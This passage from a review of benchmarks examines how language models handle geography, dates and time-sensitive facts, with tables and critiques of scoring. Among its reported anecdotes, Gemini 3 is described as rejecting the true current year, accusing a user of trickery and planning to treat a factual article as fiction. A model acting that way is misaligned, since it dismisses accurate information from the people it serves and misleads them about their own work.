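On the same coordinate task, models were less accurate when the questions were more local. Depending on the model, accuracy was 59–97% for the country, 26–73% for the province or state, and 1–23% for the city. When models named the wrong city, they still named the right country 80.4% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best at every level that Truong and colleagues single out, with 96.8% for the country and 23.0% for the city. These results fit the rough internal map that Gurnee and Tegmark found in an older model.

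Truong and colleagues moved the coordinates by up to about a kilometre to test whether models were matching memorised numbers, and accuracy hardly changed. When they gave models a city's name and latitude and asked for its longitude, the answers were within 0.1 degrees (about 11 kilometres at the equator) only 8.3% of the time. A model is therefore a poor substitute for a geocoder, even when it is given the latitude.

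Larger models recall more coordinates. In the tests by Ferreira Rodrigues and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 placed 39% of locations within the allowed distance, or 43% when it reasoned first. GPT-OSS, a 120-billion-parameter open-weight model from OpenAI, placed 72%. The test set has only 87 coordinate questions, about the United States, the United Kingdom, Ireland and Greece, so the results are weak evidence about less documented countries.

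### A remedy that changes the weights

The GeoHaluBench researchers also tried to reduce errors by training models on their knowledge graph. Their method, DynamicKTO, modifies Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which trains a model on single answers labelled good or bad. For example, an answer that classifies Ajisen Ramen as a noodle restaurant is labelled "factual", and one that classifies it as a fast food restaurant is labelled "hallucinated".

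For each answer, let r be the logarithm of the new model's probability for that answer divided by the original model's. Let z₀ measure how far the new model has moved from the original overall. Training tries to increase

σ(β(r − z₀)) for a true answer, and σ(β(z₀ − r)) for a false one,

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. True answers therefore become more probable and false ones less so. The constant β controls how closely the new model stays to the original, and a higher value keeps it closer. Standard KTO uses one β for everything. DynamicKTO uses 0.1 for entities, 0.3 for relations and 0.5 for attributes, because the researchers found that the three groups differ in difficulty.

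With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, DynamicKTO scored 48.6% on the version of GeoHaluBench with an abstain option. That was 13.5 percentage points above the untrained model, which scored 35.1%, and 11.1 points above the best standard KTO run, which scored 37.5%. The headline improvement of 29.6% is the 11.1-point gain divided by 37.5. It compares two training methods on one model, so it does not mean that hallucinations fell by 29.6%.

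The gain was smaller for a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, whose score rose from 18.1% to 24.3%, still below the 26.9% expected from random guessing on this version. The Llama model also lost some general knowledge, as its score on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, fell from 69.2% to 63.8%.

It is also unclear why DynamicKTO works as well as it does. It scored 57.2% on entities, while standard KTO scored 43.3% with the same β of 0.1, so the choice of β for entities cannot explain the difference by itself. The researchers made sure that no training item was identical to a test question, but the published training examples and the test both concern Beijing. The result therefore does not show that the method would help with a city left out of training.

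### Distance and direction

Calculating with coordinates requires no knowledge of places, and some models are now very good at it. In tests by Truong and colleagues, GPT-5.1 scored 99.9% on both distances between two pairs of coordinates and compass bearings, but it named the right city for only 2.5% of coordinates. Models did worse on harder geometry. GPT-5.1 scored 43.4% on the area of a polygon on the Earth's surface, and GPT-5-mini scored zero.

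One of the direction tasks looks faulty. GPT-5-mini scored 99.8% on bearings but 46.6% when it had to choose north, south, east or west for the direction between two coordinates. One sample question asks for the direction from a point in Kenya to one in Portugal, and the marked answer is west. The paper's bearing formula gives about 321 degrees, which is closer to north.

Models make a different error when they are given place names without coordinates. Truong and colleagues reused an older set of 22 direction questions. Models tended to put Toronto north of Portland, Oregon, although Portland is almost two degrees farther north. They apparently knew which country each city is in and reasoned that Canada is north of the United States. Once the prompt included both cities' coordinates, they answered this type of question correctly.

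Other tests need no place names or coordinates. In *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions*, Cohn and Blackwell (2025) used 5,760 questions generated from six templates. For example, someone walking south along the east shore of a lake has the lake to the west, but on the east shore of an island, the sea is to the east. Random guessing among eight directions would score 12.5%. The best model scored 60% in their 2024 test. A year later, the best was OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, with 92%.

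Even o1 scored only 55% on the template about a person walking beside a road. GPT-4.5 missed every question from that template and no others, and Cohn and Blackwell suspect that its training data included the benchmark. Accuracy also varied with details that should not matter, such as whether the traveller was "he" or "she" and whether they were hiking or riding a unicycle.

A model can score perfectly on these templates without a general grasp of direction. In *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?*, Andreakis, Blackwell and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 that initially scored 4.38%. After training on about 78% of the questions, it answered all the rest correctly. But when they trained it only on the first lake template, it gave the exact opposite of the right answer to every island question, scoring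 0%. When they left "north-east" and "south-west" out of the training prompts, it scored 33.3% on questions containing them. Leaving out "unicycling" made no difference. They conclude that the model matches sentence patterns rather than building a picture of the scene.

This result shows that a high score on a template test is weak evidence of how well a model will answer differently worded questions. It comes from one very small model, and large reasoning models may work differently.

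Reasoning before answering helps more with directions than with recall. Ferreira Rodrigues and colleagues tested models on StepGame, in which a model must combine several statements about relative positions to work out where one object is relative to another. Reasoning raised the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3's score from 23% to 53% on StepGame, but by only four points on recalling coordinates. Size did not help GPT-OSS on StepGame, where it scored 72% with 20 billion parameters and 64% with 120 billion.

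### Topology

Topology concerns relations such as touching, overlapping and containing, which do not depend on distance. If a clinic is inside a park and the park does not touch a lake, then the clinic does not touch the lake either. *QSTRBench* (Cohn and Blackwell, 2026) tested 32 models on such inferences, using nine formal systems for reasoning about space or time. Most of the 1,806 questions in the main set give the relations between x and y and between y and z, and ask for every possible relation between x and z.

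Every model did better than guessing, but none answered all the questions consistently. The easiest system only orders points in time, and the hardest has 22 relations between regions. Cohn and Blackwell also wrote versions with made-up names for the relations, generated from letter patterns in *Pride and Prejudice*, to make it harder for a model to repeat a published table of answers. These questions are more abstract than anything a traveller would ask, but they isolate errors of inference well because the prompt describes the relations and no fact about a real place is missing.

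### MapEval, where the facts come with the question

*MapEval* (Dihan, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) contains 700 multiple-choice questions that combine facts and inference about 180 cities in 54 countries. Typical questions ask for restaurants near the Louvre rated above 4.0, or for an afternoon schedule in New York that includes a museum, a coffee break and a park. Of these questions, 400 come with an image of a map. The other 300 come in two forms, one with a text containing relevant map data and one in which the model must retrieve the data through Google Maps tools. Because models are given map information or retrieve it, MapEval does not test parametric knowledge, although it is often cited as evidence of poor geographic knowledge.

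The best model scores were 66.3% with text, 64.0% with tools and 61.7% with images. Two members of the research team also took the test, and the better of their scores was 86.7% with text and 82.2% with images. *Trust Before Autonomy* (2026), a review of AI systems for crisis response, calculates that the 11 models tested in both text forms scored an average of 16.5 points lower when they had to fetch the data themselves. Some of them passed the wrong parameters to the tools or repeated the same request endlessly.

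Dihan and colleagues separately analyzed 47 questions about straight-line distance and 24 about compass direction. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, answered 51.1% of the distance questions correctly from the text alone and 85.1% with a calculator. GPT-4o-mini's score on the direction questions rose from 29.2% to 91.7% with a calculator. The models already had the map data, so most of their errors without the calculator were errors in computation.

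Each form also includes 20 questions that the available information cannot answer, such as which road avoids flooding in heavy rain. With text, Gemini 1.5 Pro recognised 85% of them and most other models 45% or fewer. People recognised only 65%, so some of these questions may be hard to identify as unanswerable. Automatic grading can also understate a model's score. In an open-ended version of the test, an AI grader marked 55% of Claude's answers to the unanswerable questions correct, but *Trust Before Autonomy* reports that a manual check found about 80% correct.

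Scores have risen since. *Spatial-Agent* (2026) reports 71.9% on the version with tools, using GPT-5 in a system designed for geographic questions. That is about eight points above the best result of 2025 and 15 below the human score. The system's design matters as well as the model, since it raised the older GPT-4o-mini's score from 23.0% to 45.2%. Truong and colleagues retested 66 MapEval questions and found that adding coordinates to the prompt raised accuracy from 75.8% to 81.8%, a difference of four questions. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may already have closed more of the gap with the human score.

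## Tests of dates, durations and facts that change

Suppose someone asks a model how many days are left before a clinic's winter timetable ends. The model has to use the timetable that applies this winter, get today's date right, and count the days until the end date. A wrong answer does not show which step failed, and benchmarks often combine all three in one score.

A test can isolate one step in answering a question by supplying the others. If a question names a past date and requires no counting, a wrong answer suggests that the model doesn't know which fact was true at that time. If the prompt supplies every fact, the model only has to calculate. To test a model's sense of the present, researchers can ask it what year it is or see which verb tense it uses for a given year.

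### Which fact held when

*Temporal Referential Consistency* (Bajpai and Chakraborty, 2025) introduced TEMP-ReCon, a benchmark that tests the same fact using a date and using a sequence of events. For example, one question is which employer the historian Jaroslav Pelikan worked for right before January 1949, and another is which he worked for right before Concordia Seminary. Pelikan joined Concordia in January 1949, so the answer to both is Valparaiso University. The English test set has 4,426 queries about the years 1001 to 2022.

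The benchmark measures how often a model answers each form correctly, how often its two answers match (whether right or wrong), and how often they match and are correct. The table gives selected results in percent. Each prompt included three worked examples, except those for the specially trained model in the last row.

| | Correct by event | Correct by date | Answers match | Match and correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
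| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with written reasoning | 40.2 | 36.4 | 42.2 | 29.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, plain examples | 36.4 | 25.4 | 33.8 | 19.2 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), with written reasoning | 17.8 | 13.5 | 23.3 | 10.4 |
| Bloomz (7 billion), plain examples | 1.4 | 0.7 | 38.8 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion), trained for consistency | 17.3 | 16.9 | 42.6 | 13.7 |

Models usually did better when the question named an event. This is probably because biographies list jobs in order, so a model can learn that Valparaiso came before Concordia without learning when Pelikan moved. The gap is small for Gemini, the best model, at 3.8 points, or 1.2 points on a score that gives partial credit for overlapping words.

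Missing knowledge is the larger problem. According to the figures in the first row, Gemini answered neither question correctly in 52.4% of pairs. In another 18.6% it answered only one correctly, which suggests that it had stored the fact but could not always retrieve it.

Some wrong answers are one entry away from the correct one in a sequence. A Llama model trained by an earlier method was asked which position the British politician St John Brodrick held right before November 1885. It answered that he was a member of the 23rd Parliament, but the dataset has that position starting in November 1885. The correct answer was member of the 22nd Parliament. The model answered correctly when the question named the 23rd Parliament instead of the date.

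Bajpai and Chakraborty also trained Llama 3.1 to connect the two forms. The model learned to include the event in its written reasoning when a question gave a date, and the date when a question gave an event. This raised the share of matching answers by 19 percentage points over prompting with written reasoning, but the share of answers that both matched and were correct rose by only three points. The training made the model more consistent without teaching it many of the missing facts.

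A common check is to ask a question in two ways and trust the answer if both replies agree. Agreement was useful evidence for Gemini, because 69% of its matching answers were correct, compared with about 40% of all its answers. But only 32% of the trained Llama model's matching answers were correct.

A model can also give a wrong answer about the past because it knows what happened later. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) gives the example of asking when, as of 2019, the Tokyo Olympics were scheduled to take place. The right answer is 2020, but a model may answer 2021 because it has learned about the postponement. Questions about a timetable or law as it stood on a past date carry the same risk.

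### Answer keys that go out of date

Tests can also become outdated when facts change. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a benchmark from 2023 that lists China as the most populous country. The benchmark marks the correct answer, India, as wrong.

The researchers used a search system to find current answers, as of 19 July 2025, to the time-sensitive questions in five popular benchmarks. They counted how often the answer key differed from the current answer, and how often a model was marked wrong for giving the current answer. The table shows both rates as percentages of the time-sensitive questions, which are only a part of each benchmark.

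| Benchmark | Released | Outdated answer keys | Current answers marked wrong (range over eight models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 37.1 | 9.2–19.9 |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 63.8 | 7.6–17.1 |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 24.2 | 9.5–24.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 36.9 | 8.1–23.1 |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 28.3 | 10.5–22.5 |

Outdated answer keys are a real problem, but these rates are probably too high. When annotators checked samples of the search system's answers, about 90% matched the evidence it had found. Most of the other 10% would disagree with the answer key and so be counted as outdated keys. The 64% rate for BoolQ is especially doubtful. Its questions are yes-or-no, so two unrelated answers would disagree only about half the time. The higher rate suggests that something besides changing facts is involved, such as mismatched answer formats.

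Jiang and colleagues conclude that outdated answer keys penalize newer models more, because GPT-4o-mini and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 had relatively high rates. But their search system used the same two models, one to extract answers and the other to decide whether to keep searching. These models' answers may therefore have matched the system's results more often than other models' answers did, including when the results were wrong.

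Old text in the prompt can also lead a model to give outdated answers. Each BoolQ question comes with a supporting passage that is relevant but describes the world as it was several years earlier. Without the passage, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 agreed with current facts 2.7 percentage points more often than with the answer key. With the passage, it agreed with the answer key 12.2 points more often than with current facts.

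### Calculating with invented facts

A benchmark can test calculation separately from memory by using invented facts. *Test of Time*, which Fatemi, Kazemi and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this for questions about the order and timing of events. A question in this style might state that person A held a post from 1983 to 1987 and that person B held another from 1985 to 1990, then ask for how many years both were in office. Because A and B do not exist, a model cannot recall the answer from its training data. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, notes that the benchmark also varies the structure of the facts, the type of question and the order in which the facts appear.

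The other half of *Test of Time*, called "arithmetic", covers everyday calculations with dates, durations, schedules and time zones. The "semantic" half also involves calculation, as two of its eight question types require working out a duration or counting events in an interval. When Abbood and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the questions, it judged that 679 semantic questions required substantial quantitative reasoning, compared with 41 arithmetic questions. A low semantic score therefore does not by itself show that a model misunderstands the order of events.

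*When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) reran *Test of Time* on several models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 66.9%, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano 32.0%, and four open-weight models between 5.5% and 27.4%. These scores are a poor measure of ability because the official grading program cannot read an answer with a missing field and counts it as wrong.

The same paper's own benchmark, CivilTime-Bench, separates formatting errors from wrong answers. It covers cases where ordinary addition doesn't work for clock times. On the night when clocks go forward in the United States, one minute after 1:59 a.m. is 3:00 a.m. When clocks go back, a time such as 1:30 a.m. occurs twice, so the correct answer may be a pair of moments. Other questions involve the international date line, or places such as Kathmandu, which is 5 hours and 45 minutes ahead of Coordinated Universal Time.

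GPT-5-nano answered 76.9% of 1,000 computer-generated questions correctly. All of its answers had a valid format, so the other 23% were real errors. On 500 questions that were more natural, written by a language model and checked by people, it scored 73.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 57.8%. Four open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters scored between 10% and 28%, and a fifth mostly repeated its prompt. All of these models are small, and the 128-token output limit left little room to work through a problem, so the results do not show how a large reasoning model would do.

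Reminding models of the rules and the required format had mixed effects. For Phi-4, an open-weight model from Microsoft, the reminder raised the share of answers in a valid format on the generated questions from 74.6% to 97.8% but lowered accuracy from 40.8% to 35.8%. On the natural questions, it raised accuracy from 28% to 45%.

Training helped mainly with questions that resembled the training set. After training on about 60,000 generated examples, four open-weight models scored 75–87% on new generated questions but 37–45% on the natural ones. Abbood and colleagues found the same pattern with other temporal datasets.

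### Time Puzzles, with and without tools

Most real questions require both recall and calculation. In *Measuring Iterative Temporal Reasoning with Time Puzzles*, Wang and Dong (2026) gave models puzzles that list several clues and ask for every date that fits all of them. They wrote each puzzle in two versions to measure how much recall and calculation each contribute.

For example, a puzzle might state that Siim Kallas is Estonia's finance minister, that it is a leap year, and that the day is the second Friday in November. Kallas held the post from 1999 to early 2002, and the only leap year in that period was 2000, so the answer is 10 November 2000. The second version would give the dates of Kallas's term, so the model would not need to recall or look them up.

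The benchmark has 600 puzzles, each with one to six correct dates, and a model must name every correct date to score on a puzzle. The table shows accuracy without tools, in percent.

| | Clues that require recall | Clues with dates spelled out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.3 | 84.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.2 | 63.0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 15.8 | 60.2 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 9.3 | 41.8 |

Spelling out the dates removed about two-thirds of GPT-5's errors. Most of its failures therefore came from difficulty recalling the facts, or from having to recall and calculate in the same problem. The rewriting may also have removed some calculation, since the clues included Chinese zodiac years and other calendar relations. The events were all from 2023 or earlier, so GPT-5's September 2024 knowledge cutoff does not explain the errors. One of the researchers, using a web browser, solved 80% of a sample of 30 puzzles.

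Web search consistently improved scores, but the models almost always did better still when the puzzle gave the dates. Even when search returns the right page, the model may not extract the right dates or apply them to every clue. Access to a tool that runs code lowered GPT-5's accuracy on the puzzles that required recall, with or without search. A few lines of code can check every date in a century, but they rely on the dates the model puts into them, and the experiment forced the model to use the tool without teaching it a good method.

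Longer instructions did not help either. When Wang and Dong added a detailed step-by-step procedure to the prompt, GPT-5 fell from 55.3% to 47.3% on the version that required recall and from 84.7% to 77.7% on the other. The procedure gave general advice on solving puzzles and no facts about the events. On a fresh set of 600 puzzles with the original prompt, GPT-5 scored 50.1%, so differences of about five points may come from the choice of puzzles. (SPAN, a benchmark on converting dates between calendars, tests a narrower kind of calculation.)

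### Drowzee: questions from temporal logic

Writing such questions by hand is slow, and people make mistakes in the answers. *Detecting LLM Fact-conflicting Hallucinations Enhanced by Temporal-logic-based Reasoning* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes Drowzee, a program that generates both the questions and the answers. It collects facts from Wikipedia and the related database Wikidata, including the years when events began and ended. It then combines these facts using operators from temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time.

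The operator "finally" states that something is true at some point in a period, and "globally" states that it is true throughout. Suppose an event lasted from year s to year e, and a question asks about the period from a to b years after year t. The answer is yes

for "finally" if s − b ≤ t ≤ e − a, and for "globally" if s − a ≤ t ≤ e − b.

One question is whether the original television series *Ben 10* "finally" aired between one and three years after 2000, so a is 1 and b is 3. The series ran from 2005 to 2008, so s is 2005 and e is 2008. The answer is yes for any starting year from 2002 to 2007. Since 2000 is outside that range, the answer is no, and the series indeed did not air in 2001, 2002 or 2003.

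Claude 3.5, an Anthropic model from 2024, answered yes. Its explanation gave the correct dates, from December 2005 to April 2008, but placed them "within the specified period from 2001 to 2003". The model recalled the dates correctly but compared the two ranges incorrectly.

Drowzee also tries to distinguish these causes automatically. It prompts the model to explain its answer, extracts the facts and relations from the explanation, and compares them with Drowzee's own. On 1,800 questions about time, nine models hallucinated 16.7% to 39.2% of the time. Inference errors were more common than knowledge errors. The operators "finally", "globally" and "until" caused the most hallucinations, and negation caused the fewest.

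These rates depend heavily on how the test works. Drowzee counts "I don't know" as a correct response, the opposite of GeoHaluBench's rule, so a model could avoid every hallucination by never answering. Its templates also produce odd English, such as asking whether an event "globally happened" in a period. A language model rewords the questions, but some errors may still come from misreading them. The division between inference and knowledge is rough, since Li, Song and colleagues used GPT-4 to help categorise the hallucinations, and a manual check of 100 found its categories about 71% accurate.

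The nine models also hallucinated less on the temporal questions than on 7,200 questions without temporal logic, where their rates ranged from 24.7% to 59.8%. The two sets differ in their facts and wording, so this comparison does not show that questions about time are easier in general. The models were GPT-4o and older or smaller ones, so the rates are mainly of historical interest. The method is still useful because it can generate new questions with reliable answers whenever the underlying facts are correct.

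### What a model takes "now" to be

Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues found that models have a default current year. The year a model states and the year its verb tenses imply come from different stages of training.

The implied year comes from pretraining. In 13 base models, it differed from the actual cutoff by 10 months on average. The stated year comes from later training to follow instructions. When van Adrichem and colleagues moved every year in that later training data forward by 200, a 1-billion-parameter model gave the current year as 2223. When they removed the years, it gave 2021. Such a model learns the current year as it learns other facts, from text that was already out of date when training ended.

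Putting the year in the prompt, the obvious remedy, works better in some models than in others. The finding that it almost always changes the stated year but rarely the implied one comes from one 1-billion-parameter model. In the Qwen 3.5 family, models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters stated the year from the prompt every time. The largest of them also changed the implied year for 53.3% of the target years, the best result in the study. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, however, stated the prompted year only 29.6% of the time.

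The study's target years ran from 1900 to 2250, and a model is arguably right to resist a claim that the year is 1905. The study did not test whether an outdated implied year leads to wrong answers about opening hours or deadlines.

A well-known case from November 2025 involved a much larger model, Google's Gemini 3. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested it a day before its release, without giving it internet access. According to Storyboard18, an Indian news site, the model kept answering that the year was 2024 because its pretraining data went no further. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that it accused Karpathy of trickery and accepted the date only after it could look up current information.

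Another user found a similar error in ordinary editing work. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a newsletter writer who covers AI news describes asking Gemini 3 Pro to edit a factual article about recent events. The model's reasoning summary included a plan to treat the article as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date".

Both reports are anecdotes about one model, but they point to a problem that a test with a simple date prompt can miss. A real event after the cutoff is hard to distinguish from an invented one based on the model's training data alone, so a model trained to resist false claims may reject a true one.

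Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) found in *The Date You Didn't Set* that the software supplied with many open models, including ones from Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, inserts a date, almost always the current one, into a hidden part of the prompt. They tested how this affects the models' answers to questions that do not depend on the date, such as exam questions, mathematics problems and programming tasks.

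Across six models with 3 to 24 billion parameters, switching the date in the prompt between two dates from 2024 to 2026 changed a median of 6.6% of answers from right to wrong or the reverse. Moving the date by one day changed 4.3%, about the same as changing how many questions the computer processed at once. Most of these changes cancelled out, so accuracy typically moved by about two percentage points. The small effect of a single day looks more like general sensitivity to the prompt than use of the date.

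Implausible dates had a larger effect on two Llama models. Zahran and colleagues used a search program to find the dates that changed outputs most. When given a date in 1963, Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) lost about 20 points of accuracy on a test of following instructions. When given a date in 3846, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) lost 36.5 points on exam questions. Both scores fell mainly because the models refused to answer. The other four models had no statistically significant losses. Two dates that a faulty clock might supply, 1 January 1970 and 1 January 2000, did no more harm than other random dates.

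None of the 11 evaluation systems examined used a fixed date by default. The date in the prompt can change the correct answer to a question about the current president or this year's opening hours, so a test needs to record both that date and the date of the answer key.

### What newer models have and have not overcome

Newer models avoid most of the simplest errors. In *When 1+1 ≠ 2*, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 95.2% and GPT-5-nano 89.4% on the multiple-choice part of TRAM, an older collection of questions about order, duration, frequency and date arithmetic. Five open-weight models, mostly from 2024, scored between 40% and 51%. Both stronger models were small and inexpensive by 2025 standards. They scored much lower on TRAM's short-answer questions, at 67.0% and 43.6%, so some of their success may depend on having options to choose from.

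Large reasoning models are also close to reliable at counting and comparing dates that are already in the prompt. GPT-5 scored 84.7% on the explicit version of Time Puzzles, where one missing date makes the whole answer wrong. Nearly all the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have probably reduced such errors further. Small models can still get clock changes and unusual time-zone offsets wrong. An ordinary calendar program handles these exactly if it has the right place, date and current rules.

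Recall of dated facts about obscure people and institutions has improved less. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model in 2025, gave matching, correct answers to only 29% of the TEMP-ReCon pairs. Reasoning helped, as Calderon and colleagues also found with other facts.

A model cannot use reasoning to find out what changed after its training ended. *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* (2026), a list on a search-marketing site, gives the following dates for three models.

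| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Release | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | April 2026 | 5 months |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | June 2026 | 5 months |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | January 2025 | May 2026 | 16 months |

Training data is thinner for the last months before these cutoff dates, because less text has been written about them. Anthropic therefore publishes one date for the end of a model's training data and another for the end of its most extensive knowledge. All three models can search the web or use other tools to get newer information. In December 2026, with search turned off, Gemini 3.5 Flash would answer a question about a clinic's opening hours from training data that ended 23 months earlier, even if the prompt included that day's date.

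## Questions that need a place and a time together: the Vienna transport study

To tell a passenger whether a disruption will affect a trip across Vienna, a model must combine the route with the incidents on it at the time of travel. It can fail by matching the right route with yesterday's incidents, or by applying today's incidents to a line the passenger will not use.

*How LLMs React to Industrial Spatio-Temporal Data?* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions that need both a place and a time, using records from Vienna's public transport. It reports that nine models answered 22.22% of spatial questions and 5.5% of temporal questions correctly. Both figures come from a test with only 14 questions, and the 5.5% figure does not match the paper's results table.

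### The records and the questions

The dataset has 99,869 incident records from September 2013 to 2023, in 14 categories such as faulty vehicles, police operations, illegal parking and demonstrations. One record describes a police operation at Landstraße station on underground line U3, which began at 12:26 on 21 November 2023 and kept trains toward Simmering from continuing. Its end time is blank. ComputerVisionFans' *H&PS Hallucination Traffic Incidents Dataset*, the study's public code repository, explains that the end time is optional in Vienna's manual reporting system. Some incidents therefore have no exact recorded duration, and any answer key about durations depends on how its makers treated the missing end times.

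Four "spatial" questions give the start, destination and date of a trip and ask whether a disruption affects it. Li and colleagues took the correct routes from Google Maps. Ten "temporal" questions ask for things like the average duration of all incidents or the lines with the most disruptions at peak hours, and a program computed the answers from the records. These labels are slightly misleading, because the trip questions need both a map and a date, while most of the temporal ones need only sorting, counting and averaging.

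The models received incident records with the questions, so the study did not test parametric knowledge. But they can't have received all the records, because the prompts refer to ten years of data and, according to the ComputerVisionFans repository, the full file is too long for the major models to accept. Some excerpts were tiny. One example asks for the ten most affected stations in 2017, a year with 7,261 incidents, but in the answer key Karlsplatz has two incidents and the other nine stations have one each. One GPT-4 reply, apparently about the same excerpt, noted that it contained only nine incidents.

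### Wrong routes, wrong durations and invented stations

One question asks what the shortest public transport route is from the Haus des Meeres, an aquarium, to Roßauer Lände underground station on 21 November 2023, and whether any disruption affects the trip. The Google Maps route is a direct ride on the U4 from Kettenbrückengasse.

GPT-4 replied that there were no relevant disruptions. It suggested boarding the U3 at Neubaugasse or Zieglergasse and changing to the U4 at Landstraße. That route works but is roundabout, and it follows the U3 toward the station where a police operation stopped trains that day. GPT-4's excerpt may not have included the record of that operation. The question also gives no time of day, and the operation would affect someone travelling at 12:30 but not at 8:00. Li and colleagues marked the answer partly correct.

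Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) sent the passenger to Johnstraße, which it described as near the aquarium, then by U3 to Volkstheater and by U2 to Roßauer Lände. All of these stations exist, but the last connection is wrong because Roßauer Lände is on the U4.

A sample temporal question asks for the three longest incidents, in descending order. The paper prints one list from GPT-4, one from Llama 3 and one computed from the records. The lists have no incident in common, so both models were completely wrong in this example. The longest incident is 3 days, 20 hours and 54 minutes of construction work on one list, 18 hours and 44 minutes of construction work on another, and a rescue operation of 5 hours and 15 minutes on the third, which places it last, after two incidents of about an hour and a half. Yet the results table marks GPT-4 correct on the question, perhaps because the mark came from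 a different run.

The clearest examples of invented stations came from TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model that Li and colleagues tested separately from the nine in the results table. When they asked for the ten most affected stations, its answer began with "Rotkreuzplatz, 10", the prompt's example of the answer format. For the 2022 records, the next nine names all began with "Schönbrunn", including "Schönbrunn Palace Stables" and "Schönbrunn Palace Tables". TinyLlama's context window holds only 2,048 tokens, and a single day of records takes up more than 4,000, so the model may not have received much of the data.

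GPT-4 did much better on the 2017 version of this question, naming seven of the ten stations in the answer key. The other three it named, such as Margaretengürtel, are real places in Vienna. Nine stations were tied at one incident each, so counting a closed section of line slightly differently could change the list.

### Recounting the marks

The results table marks each answer as correct, partly correct or wrong. Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 each appear in two versions, so the nine entries cover seven different models, all from 2023 and 2024.

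| Model | Trips: correct (partly) of 4 | Times: correct (partly) of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2 (2) | 2 (1) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2 (1) | 0 (1) |
| Claude 3 Haiku, 200K version | 1 (0) | 0 (1) |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0 (0) | 0 (1) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 1 (0) | 1 (1) |
| Mistral Medium | 1 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Mistral 8x7B | 0 (0) | 3 (0) |
| Llama 3 70B, first version | 1 (0) | 0 (1) |
| Llama 3 70B, second version | 0 (0) | 0 (1) |
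| **All nine** | **8 (3) of 36** | **6 (7) of 90** |

The reported average of 22.22% for trips matches eight correct answers out of 36. For times, six correct answers out of 90 would be 6.7%, but the paper reports 5.5%, which would fit five. The paper also reports about 25% for GPT-4 on the temporal questions, which is possible only if its partly correct answer counts as half. Neither average gives credit for partly correct answers. With half credit, the averages would be 26.4% for trips and 10.6% for times.

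Even GPT-4's marks are uncertain. The paper marks its answer on average duration wrong, but the ComputerVisionFans repository marks it correct. The paper marks its answer on the disruptions with the greatest impact partly correct, but the repository marks it wrong. The paper also describes running every question at 11 settings, but the table gives only one mark per question and doesn't explain how the runs were combined. One trip is dated 19 September 2023 in the results table and 17 March 2023 in the list of questions, which is a serious discrepancy when the answer depends on the date.

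Models did better on trips than on times under every way of counting, but this is weak evidence that time is harder for them than space. Five of the eight correct trip answers came from a single question, about going from Schönbrunn Palace to the Musikverein concert hall, and without it the average for trips falls to 11%. Trip questions are also easier to guess. A model that always answered "no disruption" would get some of them at least partly right, but it could not guess the three longest incidents in a file. Mistral 8x7B had the best score on times and no correct trips, but chance could easily produce that result in so small a test.

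The low scores are more convincing than the gap. Six of the nine entries answered none of the ten temporal questions fully correctly, although all were given some of the records.

### Three ways of rewriting the data

Li and colleagues also tested whether rewriting the records would make answers more reliable. They tried three changes.

- They numbered the sentences in each incident description, by analogy with a reader's numbered notes.
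- They wrote dates in words, so that "2023-11-21 12:46:57" became the German for "12 hours 46 minutes 57 seconds on 21 Nov 2023".
- They translated the German descriptions into English.

For the first and third changes, GPT-4 had to list the ten most affected stations. For the second, it had to list the ten most affected lines and how long the disruptions on them lasted. It did this for ten samples of records, one for each year from 2014 to 2023, and at 11 temperatures from 0 to 1. At temperature 0, a model almost always picks the most probable token, and at higher temperatures it picks less probable tokens more often.

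Each answer received a score from 0 to 10 for how many items matched the model's own answer at temperature 0. A linear regression then estimated

score = b₀ + b₁ × (1 if the data were rewritten, otherwise 0) + an effect for each temperature above 0.

Here b₀ is the expected score for the original data at temperature 0, and b₁ is the change in score from rewriting the data.

| Change | Estimated effect (b₁) | p-value |
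|---|---|---|
| Numbered sentences | −0.009 | 0.985 |
| Dates in words | −0.336 | 0.161 |
| Translation into English | +1.282 | 0.0021 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if the change made no difference. Only translation had a statistically significant effect, and Li and colleagues conclude that it significantly helps reduce spatial hallucinations.

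The score cannot support that conclusion, because it measures how stable the answers are, not whether they are true. A model that gave the same false list at every temperature would score 10 each time. Something close to this happened in one sample with numbered sentences. GPT-4's answer at temperature 0 included two stations that are not in the answer key, Margaretengürtel and Heiligenstadt, and left out two that are. It repeated those ten names at temperatures 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, so those answers matched the baseline perfectly and contained the same errors.

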